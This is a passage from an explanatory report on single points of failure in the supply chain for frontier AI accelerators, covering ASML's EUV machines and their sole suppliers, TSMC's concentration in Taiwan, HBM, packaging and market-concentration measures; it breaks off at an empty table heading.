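# Single points of failure in the supply chain for frontier AI chips

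## How an AI chip is made and what counts as a single point of failure

Frontier AI chips, usually called AI accelerators, are the processors on which companies train and run the most capable AI models. Each is a package that combines computing circuits with fast memory, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Making them takes many steps across several countries, and at a few of those steps the whole world depends on one, two or three companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, lists the main dependencies. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the step that joins them to their memory. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung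 and Micron, produce that memory.

A single point of failure in this chain is a supplier, plant or place whose loss would stop production of finished chips because nothing could replace it before stocks ran out. The cause could be a fire, an earthquake, a blockade or an export ban. Market share alone is not enough to identify these points, because a step's dominant supplier may be quick to replace, and a step with three suppliers may still depend on one company that all three buy from.

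### From design to data centre

Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell-generation accelerator, starts as a circuit design. Nvidia is a "fabless" firm, which the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Making Semiconductors Brochure* (2018) describes as one that takes part only in the design stage. Its engineers lay out the chip with specialised design software, and three vendors account for about three quarters of sales of that software. Nvidia sends the finished design to TSMC, a foundry, which is a company that manufactures chips designed by others.

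TSMC starts with a blank wafer, a 12-inch disc of very pure silicon bought from one of a handful of suppliers. In the fab, or factory, machines build the chip up layer by layer. One deposits a thin film, a lithography machine projects the layer's pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and others etch the pattern into the film or alter the silicon beneath it. The cycle repeats until the wafer carries its transistors and the wiring above them. A leading-edge node is one of the most advanced processes in volume production, and its finest layers require lithography machines that use EUV light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The engineering site EmbeddedRelated explains that wafers spend most of their time in the fab waiting, so production takes weeks or months even though the machines could do the work much faster. TSMC then tests the wafer and cuts it into individual chips, called dies.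 One wafer yields dozens of usable accelerator dies.

A memory maker separately produces high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of it, more than double the capacity of the earlier H200. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), the logic die and the memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin silicon layer with wiring dense enough to carry data between them. The assembly then goes onto a substrate, a small multilayer board that connects the package to an ordinary circuit board. A packaging failure is expensive because it can scrap the processor and the memory together.

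The last stage is building the server. The *Business* section of NVIDIA's annual report describes a Blackwell system that links 72 GPUs with 36 central processors in one liquid-cooled design. Assemblers also need many other components, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) finds this part of the chain much harder to trace than the chips, with suppliers in Asia, the United States and countries close to the data centres, such as Mexico. Installation adds a further delay, but it is shrinking. The cloud company CoreWeave reported about three months between delivery and paid use in May 2025, and "within weeks" by the end of that year.

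Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates AI chip output, puts logic fabrication roughly 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships and packaging roughly 8 weeks before. *Methodology*, the documentation for Epoch AI's components dataset, gives 10 weeks for logic, with a range of 8 to 14, counted from when TSMC completes the wafer. Of those 10 weeks, testing and cutting the wafer take 1 to 4, and packaging, final assembly and final tests take about 8. The wafer's time in the fab is additional. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, gives a range of 12 weeks to more than six months for manufacturing chips in general, depending on complexity, and an accelerator belongs near the long end. An accelerator that ships in December probably entered the fab as a blank wafer around the middle of the year.

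### Bottlenecks, chokepoints and the test for a single point of failure

A bottleneck is the step whose capacity currently limits output, and it can change over time. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025 was packaging, when Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then added capacity, and during 2025 HBM became the limit. Since then, the supply of processors has also become tight. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* lists TSMC's capacity for 3-nanometre wafers among the biggest constraints, and Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses that process. NVIDIA (2026) told investors that Rubin was in full production by August 2026. The bottleneck moved because demand exceeded capacity at one step after another, not because any supplier failed.

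Advanced logic was a single point of failure in 2025 but not a bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that the same four designers consumed over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM that year but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic wafers. Makers of phones and PCs took much of the rest, so a designer who wanted more logic could outbid them. But TSMC runs about 90 percent of advanced logic capacity, and if its fabs stopped, there would be hardly any wafers to bid for.

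A chokepoint is a step that a government or firm can deliberately close to others, even while production continues. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of HBM to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. New US export controls then closed almost all of the Chinese market, cutting off Chinese chip designers. Samsung's plants kept running, and Nvidia could still buy HBM. By the second half of 2025, American designers were taking nearly all the HBM on offer.

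A node is a single point of failure when its time to recover exceeds its time to survive. Time to recover is how long it takes to restore or replace a lost supplier. Time to survive is how long production can continue without that supplier, using stocks and substitutes. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) applied this comparison to Ford's suppliers. The comparison does not require an estimate of how likely the loss is, which is useful because nobody has a good estimate of the odds of a fab fire or a blockade.

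Nvidia's accounts give a rough idea of how long its inventory would last if a supplier stopped. At the end of January 2026 the company held $21.4 billion of inventory, according to its *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*. Finished goods made up $8.8 billion, work in process another $8.8 billion, and raw materials the remaining $3.8 billion. Revenue for the quarter was $68.1 billion at a gross margin of 75 percent, as NVIDIA (2026) reported in February, so the goods sold had cost about $17 billion and the inventory covered about sixteen weeks of sales. If TSMC's logic fabs stopped, Nvidia could complete and sell the products already past that stage, about thirteen weeks' worth. If the packaging lines stopped with the half-built chips stuck inside, only the finished goods would be left, and those would last under seven weeks. These estimates are reliable only to an order of magnitude, because the figures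 include gaming and networking products as well as accelerators and exclude wafers still inside TSMC's fabs. Nvidia also had $95.2 billion of supply commitments, but any orders with the stopped suppliers would not help.

Recovery is much slower than that. The World Economic Forum's *When the chips are down* (2022), written during the chip shortage, says that moving a product to another manufacturing site usually adds six months, even where the plant already exists. Switching to a different manufacturer typically adds a year or more, since engineers must adapt the design to the new manufacturer's processes and some chips contain the old manufacturer's intellectual property. These estimates describe chips in general and assume that the new site or manufacturer has spare capacity. Even six months is well over thirteen weeks, so TSMC's leading-edge logic clearly fails the test. The gap is probably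 wider for packaging, where *How to Catch a GPU* finds no current alternative to CoWoS at comparable scale or yield.

### Measuring concentration

Lead times and stocks are hard to obtain for most suppliers, whereas market shares are easier, and analysts often fall back on them. The standard way to condense market shares into one number is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge mergers:

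HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the suppliers' market shares, written as fractions of 1. A monopoly scores 10,000. A firm with 90 percent of a market contributes 10,000 × 0.9² = 8,100, and the other suppliers add little. One rival with the remaining 10 percent would add 100, and ten rivals with 1 percent each would add 10 in total. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, so a score of 8,100 is equivalent to about 1.2 suppliers. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

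In *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Akimitsu (2026) places the inputs to AI on this scale, with values as of July 2026. The last column of the table applies the division just described.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design tools | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
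| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| EUV lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

The scores rise from the cloud companies that rent out AI chips towards the tools and materials used to make them. The score for gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, is more reliable than those for packaging and memory. It uses official statistics from the US Geological Survey, while the other two use trade analysts' estimates that change from quarter to quarter. Akimitsu adds up the squared shares of only the suppliers that a source names, so each score is a lower bound. The paper gives no score for leading-edge fabrication but reports that 92 percent of it is in Taiwan.

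The index's most serious gap as a guide to single points of failure is that it treats suppliers as independent of one another. The published score for HBM, together with a leading share of 57 percent, implies that the two smaller makers hold about 22 and 21 percent. Two of the three firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean, and grouping the shares by home country raises the index from 4,174 to roughly 6,600. Akimitsu finds a far larger jump for frontier AI models, where the index is near 500 by developer and above 5,000 by country. Separate firms can also share a supplier further up the chain, which a score for their own market does not reflect. For example, every chipmaker that uses EUV buys its machines from ASML. Scoring each layer separately also does not show that TSMC appears in both logic and packaging, so a single event in Taiwan could stop both.

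The index also doesn't measure how long it would take to replace a supplier. A monopolist scores 10,000 whether replacing it would take a month or more than a decade. Gallium scores higher than packaging, yet producers could recover gallium from alumina refineries already running outside China, without opening a mine, while CoWoS has no rival at full scale. The index leaves out stocks too. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026) describes a similar problem in shipping, concluding that the cost of closing a sea route has to be computed because the tonnage passing through does not reveal it. For both shipping and chips, the harm depends on whether buyers can find the input elsewhere in time and whether more of something else can replace it. Such substitution is usually impossible, as when a packaging line has run out of processors and has only extra memory.

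### Why a cheap input can stop an expensive chip

Gallium accounts for a negligible part of a finished chip's cost, which might suggest that it deserves little worry. A short piece of price theory shows why the conclusion does not follow. Let C be the cost of making one unit of a product, pᵢ the price of input i, and xᵢ the amount of it that each unit needs. The input's share of cost is then θᵢ = pᵢxᵢ / C, and for a producer that already uses the cheapest available recipe,

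∂ ln C / ∂ ln pᵢ = θᵢ

A 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θᵢ percent. When the price rises slightly, the bill rises by xᵢ times the increase. The producer may adjust the recipe, but since it was already the cheapest, a small adjustment saves almost nothing. Dividing the rise in the bill by C gives the percentage rise in cost.

HBM made up about two thirds of the component cost of the leading AI chips by the end of 2025, so a 10 percent rise in its price adds nearly 7 percent to that cost. If an input makes up only a thousandth of the cost, a tenfold rise in its price adds 0.9 percent, provided the recipe stays fixed, and no buyer of accelerators would change an order over that. The thousandth is an invented figure, but it is higher than the real share of many process materials. This calculation assumes that the input is for sale. If it is unavailable and nothing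 can replace it, no chips can be made at any price. Akimitsu concludes that losing the supply of such an input threatens production, while a rise in its price hardly does.

A chipmaker can outbid nearly every other user of an input that costs it almost nothing, so a partial shortage will tend to hurt other buyers, perhaps makers of cheaper electronics. Chipmakers are at risk when the remaining supply is less than they need, when a law forbids the sale, or when the only maker of a particular grade stops production. Purchasing departments can overlook these risks because they focus on the largest bills. At Ford, Simchi-Levi and colleagues found some of the largest exposures among parts on which the company spent relatively little.

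### Installed chips and new ones

A supply failure stops the flow of new AI chips delivered each year, but the compute stock, the chips already installed, keeps running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, an older Nvidia GPU used as the common unit. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Because the rest had been sold but not yet installed, chips would keep arriving in data centres for some months after the last fab stopped.

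After that the stock of chips would stop growing, and how much this matters depends on how fast it would otherwise have grown. Total computing capacity from AI chips has risen about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's sales data. If that pace had otherwise continued, a six-month gap in deliveries would leave the world with about 45 percent less compute than it would have had, and a one-year gap would leave it with about 70 percent less. Apart from breakdowns, the installed chips would keep running, so AI services could continue and developers could still train new models within a fixed total of compute.

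The same division limits what a government can do by controlling production. New accelerators come from a small number of known plants, where inspectors could count them. Those already sold are scattered among many owners, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how states could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes them as considerably harder to track.

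## Lithography: one maker of EUV machines and the sole suppliers behind it

ASML, based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, is the only maker of EUV lithography machines and sold 48 of them in 2025. It buys their optics from a single German firm, Zeiss SMT, which can build them at only two sites. Losing either company would halt deliveries of new machines, but those already in fabs would keep running for as long as someone could repair them.

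### From a tin droplet to a printed wafer

Each layer's pattern starts on a mask, a master copy that the machine projects onto the photoresist, a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. Most layers of a chip still use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a wavelength of 193 nanometres or more and comes straight from a laser. No lamp or laser produces 13.5-nanometre EUV light in useful amounts, so ASML makes it from hot tin. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes the method.

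A generator shoots droplets of molten tin through a vacuum chamber at 70 metres per second, by ASML's figures. A laser system hits each droplet twice. The first, weaker pulse flattens the droplet to give the second a larger target. The second pulse turns the tin into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons, up to 13 each according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*. The plasma gives off EUV light in all directions, and a curved mirror called the collector reflects it into the machine. ASML's latest commercial sources repeat this 60,000 times a second. Lasers of up to 40 kilowatts, the figure in heise online's *EUV Lithography* (2026), yield only a few hundred watts of EUV light.

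Almost every material absorbs EUV light, including air and glass. The whole path therefore runs through a vacuum, and mirrors do the work that lenses do in older machines. Each mirror carries more than 100 extremely thin layers, spaced so that the weak reflections from successive layers reinforce one another, and even then it reflects only about 70 percent of the light. One group of mirrors shapes the beam and directs it onto the mask. The mask is a mirror too, with an absorbing material wherever the pattern should be dark. Six more mirrors shrink the reflected image to a quarter of its size and project it onto the wafer, while mask and wafer move in step so that a narrow band of light sweeps across each chip. With about four mirrors before the mask, the light reflects some eleven times after leaving the source:

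0.70¹¹ ≈ 0.02

Laser Focus World's *The secret of EUV generation* (2017) cites a requirement of more than 200 watts from the source to get about 0.55 watts to the wafer, or roughly 0.3 percent. If the mirrors were the only loss, about 2 percent would reach the wafer. The dark areas of the mask, residual gas and protective membranes absorb some of the difference.

Small changes in mirror quality have large effects because the losses multiply with each reflection. Eleven mirrors that each reflected 71 percent of the light instead of 70 would deliver 17 percent more light, so the machine could expose wafers faster. At 69 percent, they would deliver 15 percent less. A machine built with a rival's slightly worse mirrors would therefore be much slower.

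The finest detail a machine can print follows from the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the size of the smallest feature, which is the width of one line in a pattern of parallel lines. λ is the wavelength. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect and focus. k₁ depends on the photoresist, the illumination and the mask design. It cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure of dense lines, and a value near 0.32 is realistic for EUV in production.

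| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Line width at k₁ = 0.32 | Limit at k₁ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 46 nm | 36 nm |
| EUV, standard ("low NA") | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 13 nm | 10 nm |
| EUV, "High NA" | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 8 nm | 6 nm |

Immersion machines reach a high numerical aperture by keeping a film of water between lens and wafer, but their wavelength is so long that they still print lines more than three times as wide as EUV machines do. Raising the numerical aperture of EUV machines from 0.33 to 0.55 shrinks the lines by 40 percent and fits about 2.8 times as many features into the same area. It also reduces the depth within which the image stays sharp to about a third and halves the area that one exposure covers. The smaller exposure area matters for AI accelerators because their processor dies often nearly fill the larger field of a standard machine, so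 a designer would have to split the die or join two exposures.

High NA machines have only just begun to print chips for sale. Intel uses them for certain layers of some of its laptop processors, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (July 2026). Intel has qualified those layers on both kinds of machine, so it could move them back to standard EUV. For now, AI chips depend on the standard machines, which have a numerical aperture of 0.33.

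### How ASML became the only maker

Researchers in Japan and the United States first printed patterns with EUV light in the 1980s. In 1997 Intel and other chipmakers formed a consortium, EUV LLC, that paid US national laboratories to develop the technology. ASML joined in 1999, but Nikon and Canon, the Japanese firms that then led the lithography market, did not. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, a US rival. Nikon built EUV test machines, but both Japanese firms abandoned the technology before they had a product.

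ASML also nearly failed to develop the light source. The first prototype, released in 2010, delivered 1 watt, and commercial production needed hundreds. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to put €1.38 billion into ASML's research and to buy shares in the company. ASML then bought Cymer, the San Diego firm developing the source, and later paid €1 billion for 24.9 percent of Zeiss SMT. ASML's engineers found that flattening each tin droplet before the main laser pulse raised the output, and in 2018 the source reached 250 watts, enough to expose 125 wafers an hour. Chipmakers began volume production with EUV soon afterwards. The current standard machine, the NXE:3800E, exposes 220 wafers an hour.

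A newcomer today would have to repeat that work for a market of a few dozen machines a year. It would also need a chipmaker willing to run an immature machine for years, as ASML's customers did, because many faults appear only in production. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, according to the *Strategic report* in its annual report for that year. The *Strategic report* lists Canon and Nikon as ASML's main competitors, but only in DUV machines.

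### The suppliers one step further back

Outside suppliers provide about 80 percent of an ASML machine, by value of materials. The company has about 5,100 suppliers in all. It tries to follow a rule it calls "single sourcing, dual competence", which presumably means buying from one firm while keeping a second that could do the work. ASML concedes that having several suppliers for EUV parts often makes no economic sense.

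The clearest case is Zeiss SMT, ASML's sole supplier of lenses, mirrors, illuminators and collectors. The arrangement is exclusive, and Zeiss SMT's capacity limits the number of lithography systems ASML can build. ASML warned shareholders in its annual report that if Zeiss SMT ended the relationship or could not produce for a prolonged period, "we would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business." Companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk there, but this warning is unusually specific. It also covers ASML's DUV machines, whose lenses come from Zeiss SMT too.

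Only Zeiss SMT's sites in Oberkochen and Wetzlar, Germany, can build the optical columns for EUV machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026). Zeiss SMT is adding about 25,000 square metres at Oberkochen. It broke ground in 2022, and staff moved into the first building in July 2026. That timeline is a rough guide to how long it would take to rebuild a destroyed site, although the expansion had the advantage of a working factory and trained staff next door. Machining a High NA mirror takes months, and checking it requires a vacuum chamber that weighs more than 150 tonnes. ASML finances part of the expansion and had €1.91 billion in outstanding loans to Zeiss SMT at the end of 2025.

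If Zeiss SMT stopped supplying optics, ASML could finish at most the EUV machines already under construction, plus any for which it held spare optics. ASML needed about 22 weeks to build and test a machine until recently and is cutting that to 15 or 16, its finance chief Roger Dassen told reporters, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. At 65 machines a year, a 22-week cycle means about 27 machines under construction at any moment, and a 16-week cycle about 20. The faster schedule raises output from the same floor space, but by this estimate it also cuts the time ASML could keep finishing machines without new optics from about five months to less than four.

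Trumpf, a German family-owned company, supplies the carbon dioxide laser that vaporises the tin. It calls the amplifier it developed for this laser one of a kind. The Japanese firm Gigaphoton also developed a tin-based source, using lasers from Mitsubishi Electric, but no chipmaker adopted it for production. A replacement laser would probably take years to match the power and reliability of Trumpf's. ASML builds the rest of the light source at the former Cymer business in San Diego.

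ASML's plants make different things, and the company warns that it may have no alternative capacity if one suffers a major disruption. In January 2022 a fire damaged about 200 square metres of its Berlin plant, which makes the clamps that hold wafers in EUV machines. ASML worked around the damage and still shipped more EUV machines that year than in 2021. But most of the building was undamaged, so the fire is weak evidence of how ASML would cope with losing a whole plant.

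Masks have a separate supply chain, much of it Japanese. A mask starts as a blank, a plate of glass that barely expands when heated, coated with the same kind of reflective layers as the mirrors. The Japanese companies Hoya and AGC make nearly all the blanks for EUV. A single buried defect can spoil every chip printed from the mask, so new suppliers struggle to qualify. The mask maker then writes the pattern with electron beams, using machines from IMS Nanofabrication in Austria or NuFlare in Japan.

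Lasertec, also Japanese, is the only maker of tools that inspect finished masks with EUV light, which reveals defects that other wavelengths can miss. A chipmaker that lost access to new Lasertec tools could keep using those it owned, inspect masks with DUV and electron-beam tools from other firms, or print a test wafer and examine it. The substitutes are slower or less sensitive, but they would keep a fab running. Pellicles, membranes a few tens of nanometres thick that keep dust off the mask, are easier to do without. Mitsui Chemicals makes them commercially under a licence from ASML, and TSMC has developed its own. Chipmakers can also print without a pellicle if they accept more frequent inspection and some ruined wafers.

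Among the mask suppliers, the blank makers are the most likely single points of failure. Every new design needs new masks, and blanks have no substitute. But a fab can keep printing existing designs for many months with the masks it already has, so losing one blank maker would first delay new chips, such as the next generation of accelerators.

### Output and orders

ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, of which 44 were standard and four were High NA. In April 2026 it expected to ship at least 60 standard machines that year, and by July it had raised that to about 65 (ASML, 2026). It planned to add about 30 percent for 2027 and was studying another 30 percent for 2028, which would mean roughly 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. According to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), management intended to do this without new clean rooms, mainly by shortening tests and giving production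 the floor space that research had been using.

Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (October 2026) quotes chief executive Christophe Fouquet as saying that ASML's planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand of our customers". Some customers wanted to order for 2029 and 2030. Buyers already wait more than a year for a machine, and in July Dassen described 2027 as close to fully booked.

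ASML has therefore become a bottleneck as well as a sole supplier, although a shortage of its machines limits chip output only after a delay. A machine shipped in late 2027 must still be installed and qualified, and the wafers it exposes take months more to become accelerators. A shortfall in shipments in 2027 would limit AI chips mainly in 2028 and after.

### Lost deliveries and lost service

If ASML stopped shipping, chipmakers would keep the machines they had. ASML's annual sales since 2018 add up to about 300 EUV machines by the end of 2025, and the 65 planned for 2026 and 85 for 2027 would bring the total to about 450. A halt to deliveries throughout 2027 would leave the fleet at about 365 machines, 19 percent fewer than planned. The lost capacity would be somewhat larger, since new machines print faster than old ones.

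This would affect AI developers later than other buyers, since accelerator designers can outbid phone makers for wafers. The designers could not do so indefinitely, because memory makers also use EUV and accelerators' share of the wafers is rising.

Under the test in the previous section, ASML's supply of new machines is not a single point of failure for current chip production, but its servicing of installed machines might be. ASML's field engineers work around the clock in customers' fabs and, by the company's account, solve about 95 percent of problems locally. Sales of services and upgrades came to €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of the company's revenue. If parts stopped arriving but the engineers stayed, most repairs could continue until local stocks ran out. If the engineers left too, the chipmakers' own technicians would have to maintain machines that ASML designed and still helps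 to diagnose.

ASML does not publish how long an EUV machine lasts without its support, but the wear on the collector mirror, which tin debris gradually dulls, allows a rough estimate. ASML's engineers have reported losses at industry conferences that imply a rate on the order of 0.1 percent of the mirror's reflectivity per billion pulses. At 60,000 pulses a second, a billion pulses take 4.6 hours. If the source fires 60 percent of the time, the duty cycle that Laser Focus World gives, the mirror loses about 9 percent of its reflectivity in a month and half of it in about seven months.

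Wafer output falls more slowly than the light, because the machine spends part of its time moving and aligning wafers. If exposure takes 60 percent of the cycle, a month without a new collector lowers output by about 6 percent, and seven months lower it by a little over a third. Spare collectors in the fab would delay the decline, but failures of other parts would speed it up, because a machine with a failed droplet generator or laser prints nothing. Fabs would probably strip some machines for parts to keep others running. A reasonable guess is that a fleet without parts or engineers would lose a tenth of its output within two or three months and perhaps half within a year. The largest unknown is how many spares TSMC and the others hold, which they keep confidential.

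How long it would take to restore ASML's service would depend on why it stopped. The engineers could return within weeks after a legal ban or a strike. If a disaster destroyed ASML's plants or scattered its staff, recovery would take years, because second-line engineers specialise in one or two modules and no other company trains them.

### What could take the place of EUV

Multiple patterning with DUV immersion machines is the only substitute for EUV that chipmakers already use in volume. The fab splits a dense layer into two or more exposures, or prints coarse lines and uses them as a template for finer ones. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips this way in 2018. SMIC, China's largest foundry, also uses the method because Dutch export rules keep EUV machines out of the country. By late 2025 it was making phone processors on a process denser than 7 nanometres, though still less dense than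 TSMC's 5-nanometre process. To make today's 3-nanometre designs with DUV, designers would have to enlarge the features and accept bigger, slower chips.

Extra steps also ruin more chips. If a design has 20 EUV layers and each needs three additional DUV passes, the chips go through 60 more passes. If each pass spoils half a percent of the chips, 0.995⁶⁰ ≈ 0.74 of them survive, so the fab loses about a quarter of its output, not counting the effect of the additional months of processing. These numbers are invented but moderate, and large accelerator dies would probably fare worse. Using DUV instead of EUV also does little to reduce dependence on ASML and Zeiss. ASML makes most of the world's immersion DUV machines, with Zeiss lenses, and its planned 2026 output of about 130 already has buyers. Nikon is the only other maker.

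China's EUV programme is the most serious attempt to build a rival machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year. The machine filled almost an entire factory floor and generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. The team had the most trouble with precision optics, which Zeiss SMT supplies to ASML. ASML took about eight years from 2010 to get from a prototype to a production machine, so China may also need years, though it has the advantage of knowing which approach works. Even if the programme succeeds, its machines would serve Chinese fabs first and would hardly help TSMC if ASML failed.

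Nanoimprint lithography presses a patterned stamp into liquid resist, which then hardens, instead of projecting the pattern through optics. Canon began selling a nanoimprint machine in 2023, with a stated line width of 14 nanometres, close to that of standard EUV. The stamp touches the wafer, so particles can damage both. It is also the same size as the printed pattern, so its errors print at full size, whereas standard EUV optics shrink mask errors to a quarter. Memory chips tolerate the resulting defects better than processors because they contain spare cells to replace defective ones. No foundry makes leading-edge processors with nanoimprint.

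Two American start-ups are developing new light sources. xLight wants to replace the tin plasma with a free-electron laser, which draws EUV light from a beam of fast electrons, and the US government agreed in late 2025 to invest up to $150 million in the company. Trumpf notes that making EUV light without a laser like its own would require particle accelerators the size of football pitches. xLight proposes to build a smaller one that could supply several machines at once. This would remove the need for Trumpf's lasers and ASML's tin source, but chipmakers would still need ASML's machines and Zeiss's mirrors. Substrate, based in San Francisco, uses an accelerator to produce X-rays, which have shorter wavelengths than EUV light, and plans to run its own fabs with its own machines. In October 2025 it showed printed test patterns with features of about 12 nanometres. It has yet to demonstrate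 a machine that prints thousands of wafers a day with every layer aligned to the one below, the step that took ASML longest.

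## Leading-edge chip fabrication and its concentration in Taiwan

TSMC runs more EUV machines than any other company and makes the processor dies for nearly every frontier AI accelerator. It does almost all of this work at three sites on Taiwan's west coast, in Hsinchu, Tainan and Kaohsiung. Outside China, only Samsung and Intel have comparable processes in volume production, and neither could take over more than a small part of TSMC's orders within two years.

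### How a fab learns to make working chips

A leading-edge wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over three to four months. A step that drifts out of tolerance can ruin every die on the wafer, and a single particle can ruin one. Yield is the share of dies that work. The simplest model assumes that fatal defects land on the wafer at random:

Y = e^(−A × D)

A is the area of the die in square centimetres, and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. Large dies suffer far more than small ones:

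| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² phone chip | Yield of an 8 cm² accelerator die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |

Real accelerator yields are higher than this because defects tend to cluster and designers include spare cores that can replace faulty ones. But the model explains why phone chips are usually the first made on a new process, with accelerators following a year or more later. It also shows why a yield figure is hard to interpret without the chip's size.

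Engineers raise yield by changing a step and checking the finished chips. Because wafers take months to finish, they can complete only three or four full rounds a year, although partial runs test single steps faster. A company that processes more wafers sees rare faults sooner, which favours the market leader. The work also begins years before the first sale. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei reported yields close to 90 percent on test memory for A14, a process due in volume in 2028. He said that developing such a process, building the capacity and raising output takes five to seven years.

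### Moving a design to another foundry

Moving a chip design to another foundry requires a new physical layout, although the logical description of the chip carries over. Engineers lay out a chip using the foundry's process design kit, a set of files that sets the minimum spacing of wires and describes how each transistor behaves. They fill the layout with ready-made blocks, such as memory cells and the circuits that talk to HBM, and each block works with only one process. Names like "3nm" are marketing labels, and two foundries' processes with the same name differ in density, speed and power. TSMC's 3-nanometre transistors even have a different shape from Samsung's.

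The table gives rough estimates, based on ordinary industry practice, of how long each step takes if the new foundry has a working process and free capacity.

| Step | Months |
|---|---|
| Assess the process with test chips and adapt the circuit blocks | 6–12 |
| Redo the layout and verify it | 6–12 |
| Make masks and the first wafers | 4–6 |
| Find faults, correct them and run new wafers | 4–9 |
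| Qualify the chip with its memory, package and server | 3–6 |
| Raise output to full volume | 6–12 |

The first five steps take 23 to 45 months in total, and an emergency effort that overlapped them might save a few months. Wei estimates that choosing a foundry's technology and bringing it to volume production takes about five years. His estimate includes time to prepare capacity, and he has an interest in making the move sound hard. Still, the move would probably take at least two years, and three or four are more likely for a large accelerator.

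Money is a minor obstacle to porting a chip. Designing a 3-nanometre chip from scratch costs around $590 million by industry estimates, and a port would cost less. Nvidia earned more than $590 million per day in the quarter to January 2026. Engineers are scarcer, since a team that rebuilds an old chip isn't designing the next one. Nvidia replaces its flagship about once a year, so a port begun after a disaster would deliver a chip two or three generations old.

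Companies that plan for two foundries from the start can avoid most of the delay of switching later. Apple had both Samsung and TSMC make its A9 phone processor in 2015, with a separate layout for each. In 2020 Nvidia used TSMC for its data-centre GPUs and Samsung for its gaming GPUs. Tesla has arranged for both foundries to make its AI5 chip. No designer of the leading data-centre accelerators plans its main product for two foundries.

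### How much of the leading edge is in Taiwan

The familiar figure of about 90 percent for Taiwan's share of leading-edge capacity comes from a 2021 study by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. The study estimated that Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres in 2019, when that category consisted mostly of TSMC's 7-nanometre lines. A 2024 study by the same two organisations put the share at 69 percent for 2022. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, included chips up to 16 nanometres in its count for 2023, which brings in older fabs in the United States and China.

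| What counts as advanced | Year | Taiwan | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic capacity below 10 nm | 2019 | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| Logic capacity below 10 nm | 2022 | 69% | 31% | 0% |
| Foundry capacity at 16 nm and below | 2023 | 68% | 11% | 12% |
| Output at 3 to 5 nm (estimate) | 2025–26 | about 83% | up to 10% | about 7% |

Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of advanced fabrication at about 90 percent and world output of 3- to 5-nanometre wafers at 3.2 to 3.5 million a year. TSMC planned its first Arizona fab for 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year, which is about 7 percent of world output. Subtracting that 7 percent from TSMC's share leaves roughly 83 percent in Taiwan. Samsung accounts for most of the remainder.

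Studies of capacity count installed machines, while Epoch AI's estimate is based on TSMC's revenue. A Samsung line counts in full towards capacity even if it is half idle or half of its dies are defective, but it adds much less to output. Output is the better measure for accelerators, so Taiwan's share is closer to the old figure of 92 percent than to 69 percent.

The share is even higher at the newest nodes. The next table lists where TSMC runs each node and some of the accelerators that use it.

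| Node family | Accelerators | Taiwan site | TSMC sites abroad at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
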